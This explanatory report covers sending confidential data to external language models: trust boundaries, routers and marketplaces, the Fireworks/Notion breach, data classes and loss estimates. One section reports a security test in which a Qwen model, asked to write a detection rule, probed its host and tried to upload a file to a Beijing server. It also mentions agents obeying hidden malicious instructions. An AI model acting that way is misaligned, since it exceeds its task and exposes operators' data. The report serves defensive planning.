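# Sending confidential data to outside language models: trust boundaries, data governance and assurance

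## How an LLM pipeline sends data to an outside model

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text, and often images, and produces text in reply. The strongest models run on racks of specialised processors that few organisations own. Most organisations therefore use them through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send a request over the internet to the company that runs the model and receive an answer. Many organisations also run a smaller model on their own machines for part of the work. An insurer or hospital that uses both has to decide which requests may go to the outside model, because each one carries information to computers it does not control. It also needs reason to believe that the outside company will treat the information as agreed.

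### Trust boundaries

Data sent to an outside model crosses what security engineers have long called a trust boundary, a line in the design of a system that separates areas with different levels of trust. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling*, a guide for software designers, gives the line between the public internet and a private network as an example. Designers draw the system as a data-flow diagram, label each arrow with the kind of data it carries, and often mark the boundary in dashed red.

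With an outside language model, the trust boundary is the line where data passes from systems an organisation controls to systems it does not. The trusted environment inside that line is the machines, software and staff that the organisation controls and accepts as safe for a given class of data. A server that is safe enough for internal memos may not be safe enough for medical files. The main worry with an outside model is data going out, whereas much of the practice around trust boundaries concerns data coming in, where the receiving side checks who is calling and treats the data as suspect. Microsoft notes that designers may need to block some data from crossing a boundary at all. A sovereign cloud, which serves customers who must keep data under one country's control, has to store that data inside its boundary, and in some cases health records under HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, should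 not cross one.

Some engineers prefer the phrase "security boundary" to "trust boundary". Shostack + Friends' blog post *Why do we call them trust boundaries?* includes one argument for keeping "trust" from the privacy researcher Kim Wuyts, who says the word covers privacy, which "security" tends to leave out. For example, a provider can defend its servers well against intruders and still read and keep everything its customers send.

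### From question to answer

In the basic pipeline, a user types a question into an application, such as the chat window of a claims system. The application gathers the background the question needs and builds a request. A local model inside the trusted environment may answer by itself. If the question is too hard for it, a router forwards the request to an external model. The router is software or a service that chooses a model or provider for each query. The external model's answer returns along the same path, and the application shows it to the user, sometimes after the local model has used it to write a fuller reply.

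In *Controlling What You Share*, Ramírez, Birch and Titov (2025) built a research version of this arrangement in which the local model also rewrites the query to hide private details before sending it. If a check finds that the rewritten query still reveals too much, the local model answers alone.

The trust boundary depends on who runs the router, so it may not be where the diagram shows it. If the organisation runs the router itself, data leaves its control on the way to the external model, but if another company runs the router, data has already left by the time the router selects a model.

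Ordinary web encryption protects a message in transit, but the receiving server decrypts it to compute an answer. Biderman, Narayan and Ré write in *Mind the Trust Gap* that messages therefore usually sit in the cloud as plain text, where they can be inspected or stored.

### What the payload contains

The payload is everything that the application sends in one call to a model. The user's question is often the smallest part of it. The rest can include:

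- system instructions, the standing text in which a developer sets out the model's task, often with internal rules and thresholds
- retrieved documents, passages that the application has fetched from the organisation's files because they seem relevant
- conversation history, meaning the earlier questions and answers
- tool results, such as the record that comes back when the model asks for a database lookup
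- attachments, including photographs and scanned letters

Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the developer guide for its Claude models, describes the interface as stateless. By default, it does not carry the conversation over from one call to the next, so the application sends the whole conversation again each time. In the guide's examples, a two-word greeting comes to 12 tokens, the word fragments used to measure text length, and a follow-up question sent with the greeting and the reply comes to 30. A short question about one photograph comes to 1,030 tokens. If a customer gives a bank account number in the first turn of a ten-turn conversation, the application sends that number across the trust boundary ten times.

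Anthropic is also testing an alternative in which its servers store the conversation and the application sends only new content. The stored conversation expires five minutes after the last request, and Anthropic deletes it within an hour of its last use.

Payloads have also been growing. *State of AI* (2026) studied 13 months of traffic, ending in November 2025, on OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many different models. Buteau's *AI traffic is becoming workflow traffic* cites its finding that the average prompt grew roughly fourfold. A control that inspects only what the user typed therefore misses most of the data sent to the model.

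### Why organisations send queries out

One reason is the quality of the answers. On OpenRouter, proprietary models, which customers can use only through a provider, handled about 70% of tokens on average in the period that *State of AI* covers. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had reached about a third by late 2025. *State of AI* describes proprietary systems as the upper bound of reliability and performance, particularly for regulated and enterprise work. Its data don't cover the whole market, because they leave out the use of models that companies run on their own servers.

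Hardware is another reason to use an outside model. Ramírez and colleagues point out that only a few organisations can afford the computing resources that large models need, so most users depend on commercial APIs. Paying per query also means a firm doesn't have to buy processors that would sit idle at night.

For an organisation with heavy, steady traffic, a downloaded model may be cheaper than an outside one, and combining the two can also be cheaper than sending everything out. Biderman and colleagues report that their earlier system, in which small local models worked with a strong cloud model on local data, cut API bills by a factor of 5 to 30 with little or no loss of quality.

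An organisation that runs an open-weight model locally gives up some capability and has to do its own maintenance and security work. Mahmood (2026), in testimony to a US House committee, cited an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Chinese models had lagged the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023. Chinese developers make many of the most capable open-weight models, so this is roughly how far behind a firm would be if it could run the largest of them. A firm with one modest server would be further behind. The lag also varies by task, and two House committees concluded in November 2026 that a six-month lag could no longer be assumed in cybersecurity.

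### What "untrusted" means

An untrusted external model is a model run by another party whose handling of queries the organisation cannot check for itself. "Untrusted" does not imply bad intent, and it applies even to a provider with a spotless record if customers cannot verify what happens on its servers.

Even a careful design shifts trust from some parties to others more than it removes it. Biderman and colleagues propose a design that keeps messages encrypted except inside protected hardware. They distrust the cloud provider and the data centre's operators, but trust the user's own machine, the chip makers Nvidia and AMD, and those companies' firmware. They concede that their demonstration, which ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud, did require trust in Azure.

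A provider can fail its customers through malice or carelessness, and the remedies differ. A hostile provider wants the data and will lie about taking it, so a contract does little, and the customer's protection is to withhold the data or make it unreadable. Carelessness is more common. For example, an engineer turns on a debugging log that captures whole prompts, or a support contractor still has access that nobody remembered to withdraw. Good terms and regular audits help here, because the provider wants to keep its promises and would fix the fault if it knew.

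An intruder can breach even an honest and careful provider. Ramírez and colleagues see a systemic risk in so many users depending on a few providers, since one breach could expose vast amounts of sensitive information. How much a customer loses depends largely on how much of its data the provider had stored.

A court or security agency can also order the provider to hand over records. A valid order overrides any promise the provider has made to a customer, so the customer needs to know which governments can issue one. That depends mainly on where the provider operates and who owns it.

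### Who made the model and who runs it

The country a model comes from is a poor guide to where queries go. The developer trains the model, while the operator runs it and receives the data sent to it. These are often the same company for a proprietary model, but anyone with suitable hardware can operate an open-weight model.

American companies' use of Chinese models shows the difference. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2026) investigated it for seven months, focusing mainly on Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool. Companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and good at the work, according to Smalley's summary of the findings in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026). *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (IANS, 2026) reports that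 Airbnb told the investigators it runs customised versions of Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, on servers in the United States. One version summarises roughly 250,000 customer support cases and calls a day. Airbnb has no commercial agreement with a Chinese developer. Although the committees severely criticise the practice, they accepted that hosting on American servers makes it much less likely that user data will go directly to China.

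War on the Rocks, a national security publication, notes that Chinese developers' own apps route user data through servers in China, while most users of the open weights run them on computers they control. Whether a model poses a data-transfer problem can thus depend on where it runs.

Self-hosting a model may not keep data in-house, according to Cohere, a Canadian company that sells competing models. Its *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*, published in October 2026, describes a security test in which a new Qwen model was asked to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. The model instead inspected the machine it was running on and tried to upload a short test file to an Alibaba Cloud storage server in Beijing. The attempt failed because the test environment had no internet connection.

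The behaviour occurred in fewer than one in 100,000 actions. Even so, Cohere estimated that a service with 10 million agent actions a week could see as many as 100 attempts, according to AsiaOne's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026). Cohere could not tell whether the behaviour was designed or left over from training. Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026) reports that outside researchers thought a training quirk was more likely than espionage.

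The incident adds a condition to the rule. A file of weights cannot open a network connection, but the software around it can if the operator lets the model run commands on a machine with internet access. A Chinese open-weight model on an organisation's own servers sends nothing to China so long as the organisation blocks outgoing connections. Blocking them is wise for any operator that gives a model tools, wherever the model comes from.

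The weights themselves can carry other risks. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that agents built on models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek were 12 times more likely than their American counterparts to follow malicious instructions, which matters when a payload includes documents written by strangers. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), from the anoni.net community, describes two further tests. One measured censorship of political answers in Chinese, and the other found that the security of code written by a Qwen model varied with the client named in its instructions. Both tests came from companies that publish modified versions of Qwen, and by 1 November nobody seemed to have replicated either. These findings are reasons to test a model before relying on it, but they don't affect who receives the queries.

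Buyers cannot always tell where a model came from. Anysphere built its Composer 2 model on a base model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and IANS reports that the public learned this only after an independent developer identified it.

### Four kinds of harm

Most users first picture the harm of disclosure to people, where a provider's employee, an intruder or an investigator reads a payload. This can happen within seconds of the call, even if the payload is not stored long term.

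Retention means the provider keeps a copy. Even if nobody ever reads it, a breach or court order can expose it while it exists. Some providers offer zero data retention, a commitment not to store prompts and responses after processing, subject to stated exceptions.

Text used in training helps shape a later model, which can memorise passages and reproduce them. Ramírez and colleagues note that earlier research mostly studied this privacy problem. Deleting the original file afterwards does not remove its influence from the model.

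The least obvious harm is that a provider can infer facts about the customer's business. Removing names from payloads does little to prevent this. If a manufacturer's lawyers suddenly sent hundreds of questions about merger law in Brazil, the provider could guess that an acquisition was coming even if no query contained a name. A single message can also contain clues. Ramírez and colleagues give the example of an email offering a refund, which reveals that its writer is a seller. Account data can reveal more. *State of AI* used billing details to work out users' regions, because location data in the requests was imprecise or anonymised. The paper used the results for aggregate statistics, but its method shows that an intermediary can learn about customers without reading their prompts.

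### An insurer's claims assistant

In a hypothetical example, an insurer's staff use an assistant to handle claims, sending it 10,000 queries a day. The company runs a modest open-weight model on its own servers and can send harder queries to a stronger model at an outside provider. Each day, 300 queries contain confidential information, such as a claimant's diagnosis, bank details or notes from a fraud investigation. The other 9,700 are about things like standard policy wording and how to phrase routine letters.

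A query counts towards the 300 if anything in its payload is confidential, whatever the user typed. An adjuster might ask only, "Is this covered?" To answer, the application attaches the policy, a doctor's letter, the claimant's payment record and instructions stating the sum below which the company settles without contesting the claim. The question is harmless, but the payload exposes the claimant's health and the insurer's negotiating position. If the adjuster asks four follow-up questions, the application resends the doctor's letter with each one, so all five queries count.

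If the insurer sent every query to the outside model, staff would always have the stronger model, but 300 confidential payloads a day, or 109,500 a year, would pass to another company. Keeping every query inside would prevent this, but staff would then have to use the weaker model even for the 9,700 harmless queries.

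## Tracing every company and system a query passes through

An organisation cannot decide which data may leave until it knows who would receive it. Its contract usually names only the company that bills it, but other companies may also handle the text, such as the service that picks the provider, the cloud company that owns the machines, or a backup provider that receives traffic only when the main one fails. Each system or company a query passes through on its way to the model is a hop.

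### Drawing the map

1. List the payloads. The chat window is only one source of them. Background jobs such as overnight summaries, usage statistics and software tests also send payloads, and staff tend to forget these when they describe the system.
2. Follow each payload to its last recipient. At every hop, find out which company operates the system and where it sends the text next. The trail ends at a company that passes the text to nobody else.
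3. Mark every hop that can read plain text. A phone company that carries encrypted traffic sees only its size, timing and destination. A web filter that decrypts traffic to inspect it sees the whole payload, and so does an error-tracking service that receives a copy of each failed call.
4. Repeat the exercise for retries, outages and fallback routes, which may bring in companies that normal traffic never reaches.

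For each hop, the organisation records what the operator can read, what it keeps and whose contract binds it. Where nobody knows, the organisation should enter "unknown" in the map, because readers may take an empty cell to mean that nothing is there.

### Gateways, routers, marketplaces and hosts

The companies and systems between an application and a model have overlapping names. A gateway is a single address through which an organisation sends all its model calls to manage keys, spending limits and logs in one place. An organisation can run its own gateway with open-source software such as LiteLLM.

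Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, distinguish two jobs that are both called routing. One is choosing which model answers a query. The other is brokering, in which the router passes a request for a particular model to one of several provider accounts.

A resale marketplace such as OpenRouter is a commercial broker. It holds accounts with many inference providers, the companies that run models and answer queries, and sends the customer one bill for all of them. A host owns the machines the model runs on. The host may be the inference provider itself or a cloud company that rents machines to the provider.

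Tools can have routers of their own. *TrustedARI* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes services such as Zapier and Pipedream, which connect a model to other web services, and finds that they have the same privacy problem as model routers. A pipeline that uses both kinds of router has two chains of companies to trace.

Some resellers are criminals. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) quotes Google's security researchers, who describe groups that hijack companies' access to language models and resell it. A customer who buys suspiciously cheap access may be sending its data through a server run by criminals.

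### Why a router sees everything

Transport layer security (TLS), the encryption used on the web, protects one connection at a time. The customer's encrypted connection ends at an ordinary router, which decrypts the request and opens a new connection to the provider. The router has to read the request to find the model's name, which is usually in the same encrypted message as the prompt. It also has to attach the provider's access key and count tokens for the bill. As Xie and colleagues explain, the prompt, the answer and every tool input and output are therefore in plain text inside the router while it handles the request.

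Routers normally work this way, though they need not store what they read. Xie and colleagues have built a router that uses protected hardware to hide the text from its operator, but a customer should assume that an ordinary router can read everything.

A router also makes the rest of the map harder to check. Li and colleagues point out that the customer cannot verify which provider the router called. A router could send a request for an expensive model to a cheaper one, or alter the text on the way. The customer has to rely on the router's operator for information about where the query goes after the router.

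### Why a privacy setting may stop at the first hop

A customer who turns on a privacy setting is instructing the first company in the chain. Later companies are bound only by their own contracts and policies, and the setting may not cover every service involved.

When a customer turns on OpenRouter's zero data retention (ZDR) setting, for example, OpenRouter sends queries only to endpoints that it lists as meeting that requirement. An endpoint is the address at which one provider offers one model, and its policy can differ from the provider's general policy. If OpenRouter cannot determine an endpoint's policy, it assumes that the endpoint stores data and trains on it.

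The setting affects only which provider handles the model call. It doesn't cover plugins and tools such as web search, which other companies may run under their own retention rules. OpenRouter also doesn't count temporary copies in a provider's memory as retention. In October 2026 it announced that it would screen all requests, including those under ZDR, for child sexual abuse material and might keep flagged content for review and reporting.

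The effect of the ZDR setting also depends on the type of account. Since 18 October 2026, Google has required a policy called Safety Retention for its models on Vertex, its cloud AI platform. The policy lets Google keep prompts for up to 90 days if its safety classifiers flag them, although Google does not train on them. By default, a self-serve OpenRouter account with ZDR turned on can still send queries to these endpoints, but an enterprise account cannot.

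### The Fireworks and Notion incident

In November 2026 Notion, which makes software for shared notes and documents, told some customers that attackers might have obtained their staff's chats with its assistant, Notion AI. The attackers had broken into Fireworks AI, an inference provider with more than 10,000 customers, rather than Notion itself.

According to Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026), Fireworks ran open-weight models inside Notion's product and also classified chats for Insights, a feature that helps customers understand their own use of AI. The exposed chats came from the Insights work. Someone who traced a user's question only to the model that answered it would have missed the copy sent for classification.

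Fireworks discovered the first intrusion on 6 October. According to Greig, on 23 October criminals then attacked a cloud company that hosted Fireworks' research machines, and the next day they used that company to reach Fireworks' development machines. The cloud company was one more hop behind Notion's vendor.

Fireworks first alerted Notion on 2 November about a small dataset that turned out to contain only synthetic test data. Notion cut the connection by the next morning and deleted its data from Fireworks' systems on 4 November. Two days later, Fireworks warned that the attackers might have reached customer data as well. Notion contacted the affected customers on 9 November, more than two weeks after the second intrusion. Deleting the data prevented future access to it but could not remove copies the attackers already had.

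The incident affected fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces. Notion says that for most of them, the chats had no label identifying their author or workspace and did not include the results of tool calls. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet* that this offers limited protection, because the text of a chat may itself contain a client's name, a draft contract or a password.

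Notion says that its contract barred Fireworks from keeping the data, but that its investigation found Fireworks had kept it. Fireworks says its inference service stores nothing by default and was unaffected.

A difference between live and batch processing may explain this. A batch job handles a file of requests together, so the provider has to store the file. EconoTimes' *Fireworks’ Enterprise ZDR Setting Leaves Existing Batch Files in Place* (2026) reports that Fireworks' chief executive, Lin Qiao, said customers must delete such files themselves. The company's account-wide ZDR setting is off by default, and turning it on does not erase files already uploaded. If Notion sent the Insights chats as batch files, Fireworks could have kept them even though its live service stored nothing. That would not excuse Fireworks if the contract barred all retention.

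Notion's own zero data retention (ZDR) promise to its enterprise customers would not have protected these chats either. Cornelißen notes that the promise covers requests to model providers but not features such as Insights, which require Notion to store data.

A firm whose employee pasted a draft contract into Notion AI had an agreement with Notion, Notion had one with Fireworks, and Fireworks had one with its cloud company. The text could therefore end up at Fireworks, with which the firm had no agreement. The firm can look for such companies in Notion's list of subprocessors, the other companies a provider uses to handle its customers' data.

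*Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) reports that Uber and Cursor have also traced incidents to Fireworks, although no public statement confirms that one intrusion caused all three. Uber says an attacker used the vendor's valid credentials to read driver's licence data in a cloud environment Uber had built for the vendor. Cursor says a key it had issued to Fireworks opened a store of records from its coding agents. Passwords or keys in those records led to a tampered software extension, which Cursor's marketplace served for about 11 hours.

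In both cases the attacker used standing access that a customer had given its vendor. A data map should therefore show more than outgoing payloads. It should also list every key and shared storage area that a vendor can use, and any keys that customers store with the vendor. Gonzales (2026) reports in *Notion Breach Fallout* that Notion found exposed third-party API keys after the Fireworks breach.

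### Retries, outages and fallback routes

A marketplace may routinely spread one customer's queries among several companies. OpenRouter's *Provider Routing* explains that, by default, the service weighs price, speed and reliability, then picks at random among the top-scoring providers. It also sends a small share of traffic to weaker providers to detect any improvement. If a request fails, it chooses again from the remaining providers.

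Follow-up questions go to the same provider while it keeps the earlier text in its cache, a temporary store that lets it avoid processing that text again. After that, a question may go to a different provider, which then usually receives the whole conversation so far.

The application, the gateway and the marketplace may each have their own list of models to fall back on, so turning fallback off in one leaves it on in the others. Ordinary tests rarely reveal this, because the main provider answers and the backup receives nothing.

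AI in Testing Daily's *Testing End-to-End AI Privacy Beyond Zero Data Retention* (2026) recommends simulating a slowdown or outage in a test system and checking that no traffic reaches an unapproved reseller. The test data should be fake because the test is meant to find routes the organisation has not approved. The guide also suggests putting a unique link in a test prompt and watching for three days to see whether anyone opens it.

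### Narrowing the routes

Once an organisation has a map, it can remove the routes it doesn't want. The simplest way is to name the permitted providers and make a request fail if none of them can answer. On OpenRouter, a developer can set this in each request. The defaults in late November 2026 were permissive:

| Field | Default | What the default allows | Stricter setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| `only` | Not set | Any eligible provider may receive the query | A list of approved providers |
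| `allow_fallbacks` | `true` | A backup provider may answer if the main one is unavailable | `false` |
| `data_collection` | `allow` | Providers that store data and may train on it can receive the query | `deny` |
| `zdr` | Not set | The request adds no ZDR restriction to the account's settings | `true` |

With `data_collection` set to `deny`, OpenRouter returns an error if no provider qualifies. With fallback off, a request likewise fails instead of going to another provider, according to *OpenRouter plugin*, part of the documentation for Genkit, a library for building AI applications.

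Some fields set a preference among providers without restricting which ones can receive the query. The `order` field lists the providers to try first, but with fallback on, others may still receive the query after them. OpenRouter's speed thresholds move slow providers to the end of the queue without excluding them. An organisation that has approved two providers can list both in `only` and leave fallback on between them.

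Developers can forget to set a field, so the organisation should also set its minimum rules for the whole account. The `zdr` field can only tighten the account's rule, so setting it to `false` does not switch off ZDR for an account that requires it.

OpenRouter's business and enterprise customers can keep processing within the European Union or the United States, but only if they send requests to a separate regional address. Requests sent to the general address have no such guarantee, regardless of other settings.

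These fields are instructions to the router, and the customer still has to trust the router to follow them. The organisation's own firewall can block connections to unknown addresses, but it can't control where a marketplace sends the text afterwards. An organisation that needs more certainty can contract with a provider and connect to it directly. It then loses the marketplace's automatic backup and has to decide in advance what its staff will do during an outage.

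### The answer on its way back

The answer returns through the same hops, and a router that can read it can also change it. Xie and colleagues note that the customer's software cannot verify that the answer it receives is exactly what the provider sent. An answer can also be unsafe without any tampering, for example if the model followed instructions that a stranger had hidden in a document. The application should therefore treat an answer from an untrusted model as untrusted input, like text that a stranger types into a web form.

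A model's answer can affect confidentiality because it can determine what the organisation sends next. In many systems, the answer can include a request for the application to look up a record, open a web address or send an email. The application carries out the request and puts the result in the next payload. If it carries out every request automatically, the outside model's output in effect determines which internal data leaves the organisation.

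The application should therefore limit what an answer can trigger. It can permit only a short list of actions, restrict each lookup to the current case and ask a person before it sends anything to a new recipient. It should not automatically load links or images from an answer, because that contacts whatever server they point to. Each new payload also needs the same checks as the original question, because it may contain records that the question did not.

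No such safeguard is complete. Xie and colleagues cite an earlier study that tested several customer-side defences, including policy rules and screening for unusual answers, and found that an attacker could evade each one. The application should therefore have access only to the data it needs for the task, to limit what a bad answer can expose.

### The insurer's map

The insurer buys access to its outside model through a marketplace. Its engineers trace one of the 300 confidential queries, a coverage question with a doctor's letter attached. They also trace what happens when a call fails.

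| Hop | What it can read | What it keeps | Whose contract applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer's application and local model | Whole payload and answer | Claim file and chat history | None needed: the insurer runs both |
| Marketplace | Whole payload and answer | Nothing routinely, under its ZDR terms | Insurer's with the marketplace |
| Main provider | Whole payload and answer | Nothing routinely, if the endpoint is under ZDR | Marketplace's with the provider |
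| Main provider's cloud host | Possibly everything, while its machines process the query | Whatever the provider stores there | Provider's with the host |
| Backup provider, after a failure | Whole payload and answer | Unknown | Marketplace's with the backup provider |
| Web-search company | Search terms, which may include a name and diagnosis | Unknown | Marketplace's with the search company |
| Error-tracking company, after a failure | Whole payload of the failed call | A copy for 30 days | Insurer's with the error-tracking company |

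Six outside companies can receive confidential text, and the insurer has contracts with only two of them. Its staff knew about the marketplace and the main provider. The error-tracking company surprised them because the engineers had installed its software years earlier to find bugs and never thought of it as part of the AI system.

Even if only 1% of calls go to the backup provider, it receives three confidential queries a day, or 1,095 a year.

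The insurer permits only the main provider, turns fallback off and requires ZDR without the Safety Retention exception. It also disables web search for claims and stops the error tracker from copying payloads. When the outside model is unavailable, the local model answers, even if its answer is weaker. Confidential text can now reach three outside companies: the marketplace, the main provider and the provider's cloud host. Buying directly from the main provider would remove the marketplace and give the insurer its own contract with the company that runs the model.

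## Deciding which data may leave

Once an organisation knows which companies would receive a query, it can decide what information each of them may have. It needs to settle this in advance, because an adjuster with forty claims waiting won't weigh the risks of every question. Organisations usually sort information into data classes, labels that set how people and software may handle it.

### Data classes

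A common scheme has four classes:

- public: information that anyone may see, such as a policy brochure
- internal: information for staff whose release would do little harm, such as a guide to booking leave
- confidential: information whose release would harm a customer, an employee or the business, such as a doctor's letter
- restricted: information whose release could do severe or lasting harm, such as a whistleblower's identity, and which only named people may see

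The class depends on the harm disclosure could do, whatever the format. A diagnosis is confidential whether it appears in a letter, a spreadsheet or a chat message. A payload takes the class of the most sensitive item in it.

Documents can carry labels, but text typed into a chat window has none, so the application can assign one based on where the text came from. For example, the insurer can treat everything its adjusters type on a claims screen as confidential, and everything they type into the tool for looking up standard policy wording as internal. This reduces mislabelling, but an adjuster may still paste a diagnosis into the policy wording tool.

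### The decision table

A file can be safe to send to one destination but not to another, so the organisation needs a rule for each combination of data class and destination. In the table below, a private cloud means machines that the organisation rents for its sole use and runs the model on itself. A contracted provider runs the model on its own machines under a direct contract with the organisation. An open marketplace forwards queries to many providers that have no such contract.

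| Data class | Own servers | Private cloud | Contracted provider | Open marketplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Internal | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only to named providers |
| Confidential | Yes | Yes | Only for approved tasks | No |
| Restricted | Only on machines approved for it | No | No | No |
| Unlabelled | Only on machines approved for restricted data | No | No | No |

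Some organisations would fill in the middle of the table differently. A hospital might keep confidential data out of a private cloud, while a software company might let it go to a contracted provider for any task.

The last row matters most in practice because much of what an organisation holds has no label. Refusing to send unlabelled data outside is the better default because nobody can get back data that the software sends out by mistake. When the software wrongly keeps a query inside, the user gets a weaker answer but can ask someone to correct the label.

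The US Defense Department ties data to destinations in this way. Its GenAI.mil service handles tasks and data at Impact Level 5, which DefenseScoop (2026) describes as the highest authorisation level for systems built to hold controlled unclassified information (sensitive material that is not classified). The department says more than 1.3 million of its personnel used the service in five months, so a strict limit on where data may go does not have to keep people from using AI.

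"Own servers" should mean machines that the security team has approved. 京报网's *机关、单位到底能不能用AI？* (2026), a Beijing news site's article on secrecy rules for Chinese state bodies, describes an official who used a popular open-source AI tool to analyse an internal document without asking for approval. His computer was open to the internet by default and had no access password. Attackers got into the internal network, and someone at a foreign address downloaded sensitive files.

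### Who decides and who grants exceptions

Each kind of data should have an owner, normally the head of the department that collected it, who decides whether it may leave. At the insurer, the claims director owns the claim files and the finance director owns the accounts. The security team judges whether a destination is safe, and the lawyers advise on what the law forbids, but the claims director can judge better than either how a leak would affect a claimant. The engineers who build the assistant shouldn't decide alone, because their managers will judge them on how well it answers.

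Any rule of this kind needs exceptions. When the Hong Kong government barred most civil servants from using WhatsApp, WeChat and Google Drive on work computers, it let managers approve exceptions, according to The Star's *Hong Kong bars services like WhatsApp and Google Drive from government computers* (2024). Manager approval is quick, but a manager whose team is behind schedule has a reason to approve too readily. For confidential data, the data owner should also have to approve the exception.

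A written exception should name the data, the task, the destination, the approver and an end date. Without an end date, permission for a two-week trial can last for years. The insurer's claims director might let one provider translate Polish medical letters until 31 March. On 1 April the software would block the letters again unless she renewed the exception.

An exception should also end early if the provider changes its terms. In June 2026 Anthropic began keeping all chats with its most powerful models for 30 days, so any customer that had approved those models on the understanding that Anthropic stored nothing had to decide again. *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (Forlini, 2026) quotes an adviser to companies on AI who said many companies had an "almost allergic reaction" to the change.

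### Hard cases

No payload should contain credentials, such as passwords and access keys, even if it stays on the organisation's own servers. A model doesn't need a password to answer a question about a database. If it needs a record, the application can log in and fetch it, which keeps the password out of the text. A thief can use a stolen key, as in the Cursor incident. But a key can be replaced, unlike a diagnosis, so staff who send a key by mistake should report it and replace the key the same day.

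Source code does not fit into a single sensitivity class. Some of it is already public, some is routine, and some contains the method that a company's profits depend on. It can also contain other sensitive material, such as a password in a settings file or a customer's name in a comment. A single rule for all code will therefore be too strict for some of it or too loose for the rest. It works better to label the sensitivity of each repository, the store that holds one project's code. The company can then let programmers use an outside model on the website's layout but not on the pricing engine.

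Removing names from a confidential text may not be enough to make it safe to send. If a lawyer asks an outside model about "a Belgian chocolate maker buying a listed rival with two factories in Ghent" before the merger is announced, anyone who follows the industry could identify both firms from the question and trade on the news. A useful test is whether a well-informed outsider could work out who or what the text describes. If so, the text keeps the classification it had with the names in. Text about a merger is classified as restricted until the day of the announcement, when the main facts become public and the label should change.

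Queries that are harmless individually can also reveal confidential information when combined. Over a month, a manufacturer's staff might ask how much notice French law requires for redundancies, how to word a letter to a landlord in Lyon, and what it costs to ship heavy presses to Porto. Someone who saw all three could guess that the manufacturer was closing its Lyon factory. A filter that checks each query separately would let them all through.

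The manufacturer can deal with this by labelling the project and having everyone who works on the closure use an internal model for anything connected with it, including the harmless questions. This works only for plans that somebody has thought to declare. The manufacturer could also split its queries among several providers so that each sees less, but more companies would then hold some of its data.

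An embedding is a long list of numbers that represents the meaning of a passage, and it can reveal the passage's content even though the numbers look meaningless. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists, which is how many applications find the documents relevant to a question. Someone who obtains the embeddings and can run the program that made them can guess at a sentence, compute its embedding and see how closely it matches. They can also train a model to turn embeddings back into text, which can recover much of a short passage. An embedding should therefore have the same class as the text it came from, as should a summary or a translation, unless the data owner decides otherwise. An organisation that uses an outside service to create its embeddings sends that service the full text, so the question is whether the text itself may leave.

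### Comparing savings with expected losses

Some cells in the table require judgement, such as which tasks to approve for confidential data, and an expected-loss calculation can help. The expected loss per query is the probability that the query is exposed multiplied by the loss if it is. By this measure, sending the query out makes sense if it saves more than the expected loss.

Suppose that the outside model saves the insurer 2 euros a query by helping an adjuster finish sooner, and that the chance of exposure is 1 in 100,000.

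| Loss if one query is exposed | Expected loss per query | Net result of sending it | Chance of exposure at which the gain disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 euros | 0.05 euros | Gain of 1.95 euros | 1 in 2,500 |
| 500,000 euros | 5 euros | Loss of 3 euros | 1 in 250,000 |

At this chance of exposure, the insurer breaks even on a loss of 200,000 euros. The last column shows how wrong the estimated chance could be before the decision changed. For the query with a 5,000-euro loss, the true chance could be 40 times higher and the insurer would still break even by sending it. For the query with a 500,000-euro loss, the true chance would have to be less than half the estimate to justify sending it.

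The comparison should count only the extra risk of sending data out, since an intruder can also break into the organisation's own servers.

### Where the arithmetic fails

Nobody knows the probability that a query will be exposed, and a provider's clean record is weak evidence because exposure is meant to be rare. If a company sends n queries and finds no exposures, a standard statistical rule puts the highest plausible chance of exposure per query at about 3 divided by n, with 95% confidence. The insurer would therefore need to send 300,000 confidential queries without an exposure to support a figure of 1 in 100,000, which would take 1,000 days at 300 queries a day. The rule assumes that the insurer would notice every exposure and that one exposure does not make others more likely.

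The last assumption is false, because a breach can expose everything the provider has stored. A better estimate multiplies the number of breaches expected per year by the length of time, in years, that the provider keeps each query. Suppose a breach happens once in ten years and the provider keeps queries for 30 days:

0.1 × (30 ÷ 365) ≈ 0.0082, or about 1 in 122

The expected loss on a query that would cost 5,000 euros if leaked is then about 41 euros, not 0.05. To reduce the chance of a leak to 1 in 100,000, the provider would have to delete each query within 53 minutes. The cost per leaked query might be lower in a large breach, since thieves may never use most of what they take, but it would have to fall below about 243 euros for the savings to cover the expected loss.

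An average also doesn't show how large the loss from a single breach would be. With 300 confidential queries a day and 30 days of storage, an attacker would get 9,000 queries at once. At 5,000 euros each, the loss would be 45 million euros. The outside model saves 219,000 euros a year on those queries, so it would take about 205 years of savings to pay for one breach. Whether an insurer could survive that loss may depend on its size.

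The law forbids some disclosures whatever the gain, and promises to customers or business partners rule out others. The calculation also leaves out fairness, because the insurer keeps the savings while the claimant bears much of the harm. It is therefore useful only for data that the organisation is free to send. Even then, it is better for showing what to change, such as how long the provider stores each query, than for proving that a query is safe.

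### Limits that large companies have set

Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen have reportedly restricted their use of Anthropic's models. The Information broke the story in September 2026 in *Anthropic Data Fears Prompt Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen to Restrict Model*, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter. The three companies, Anthropic and OpenAI did not immediately respond to requests for comment, according to Reuters' *Palantir, Nvidia curb AI model use over data fears, The Information reports* (2026).

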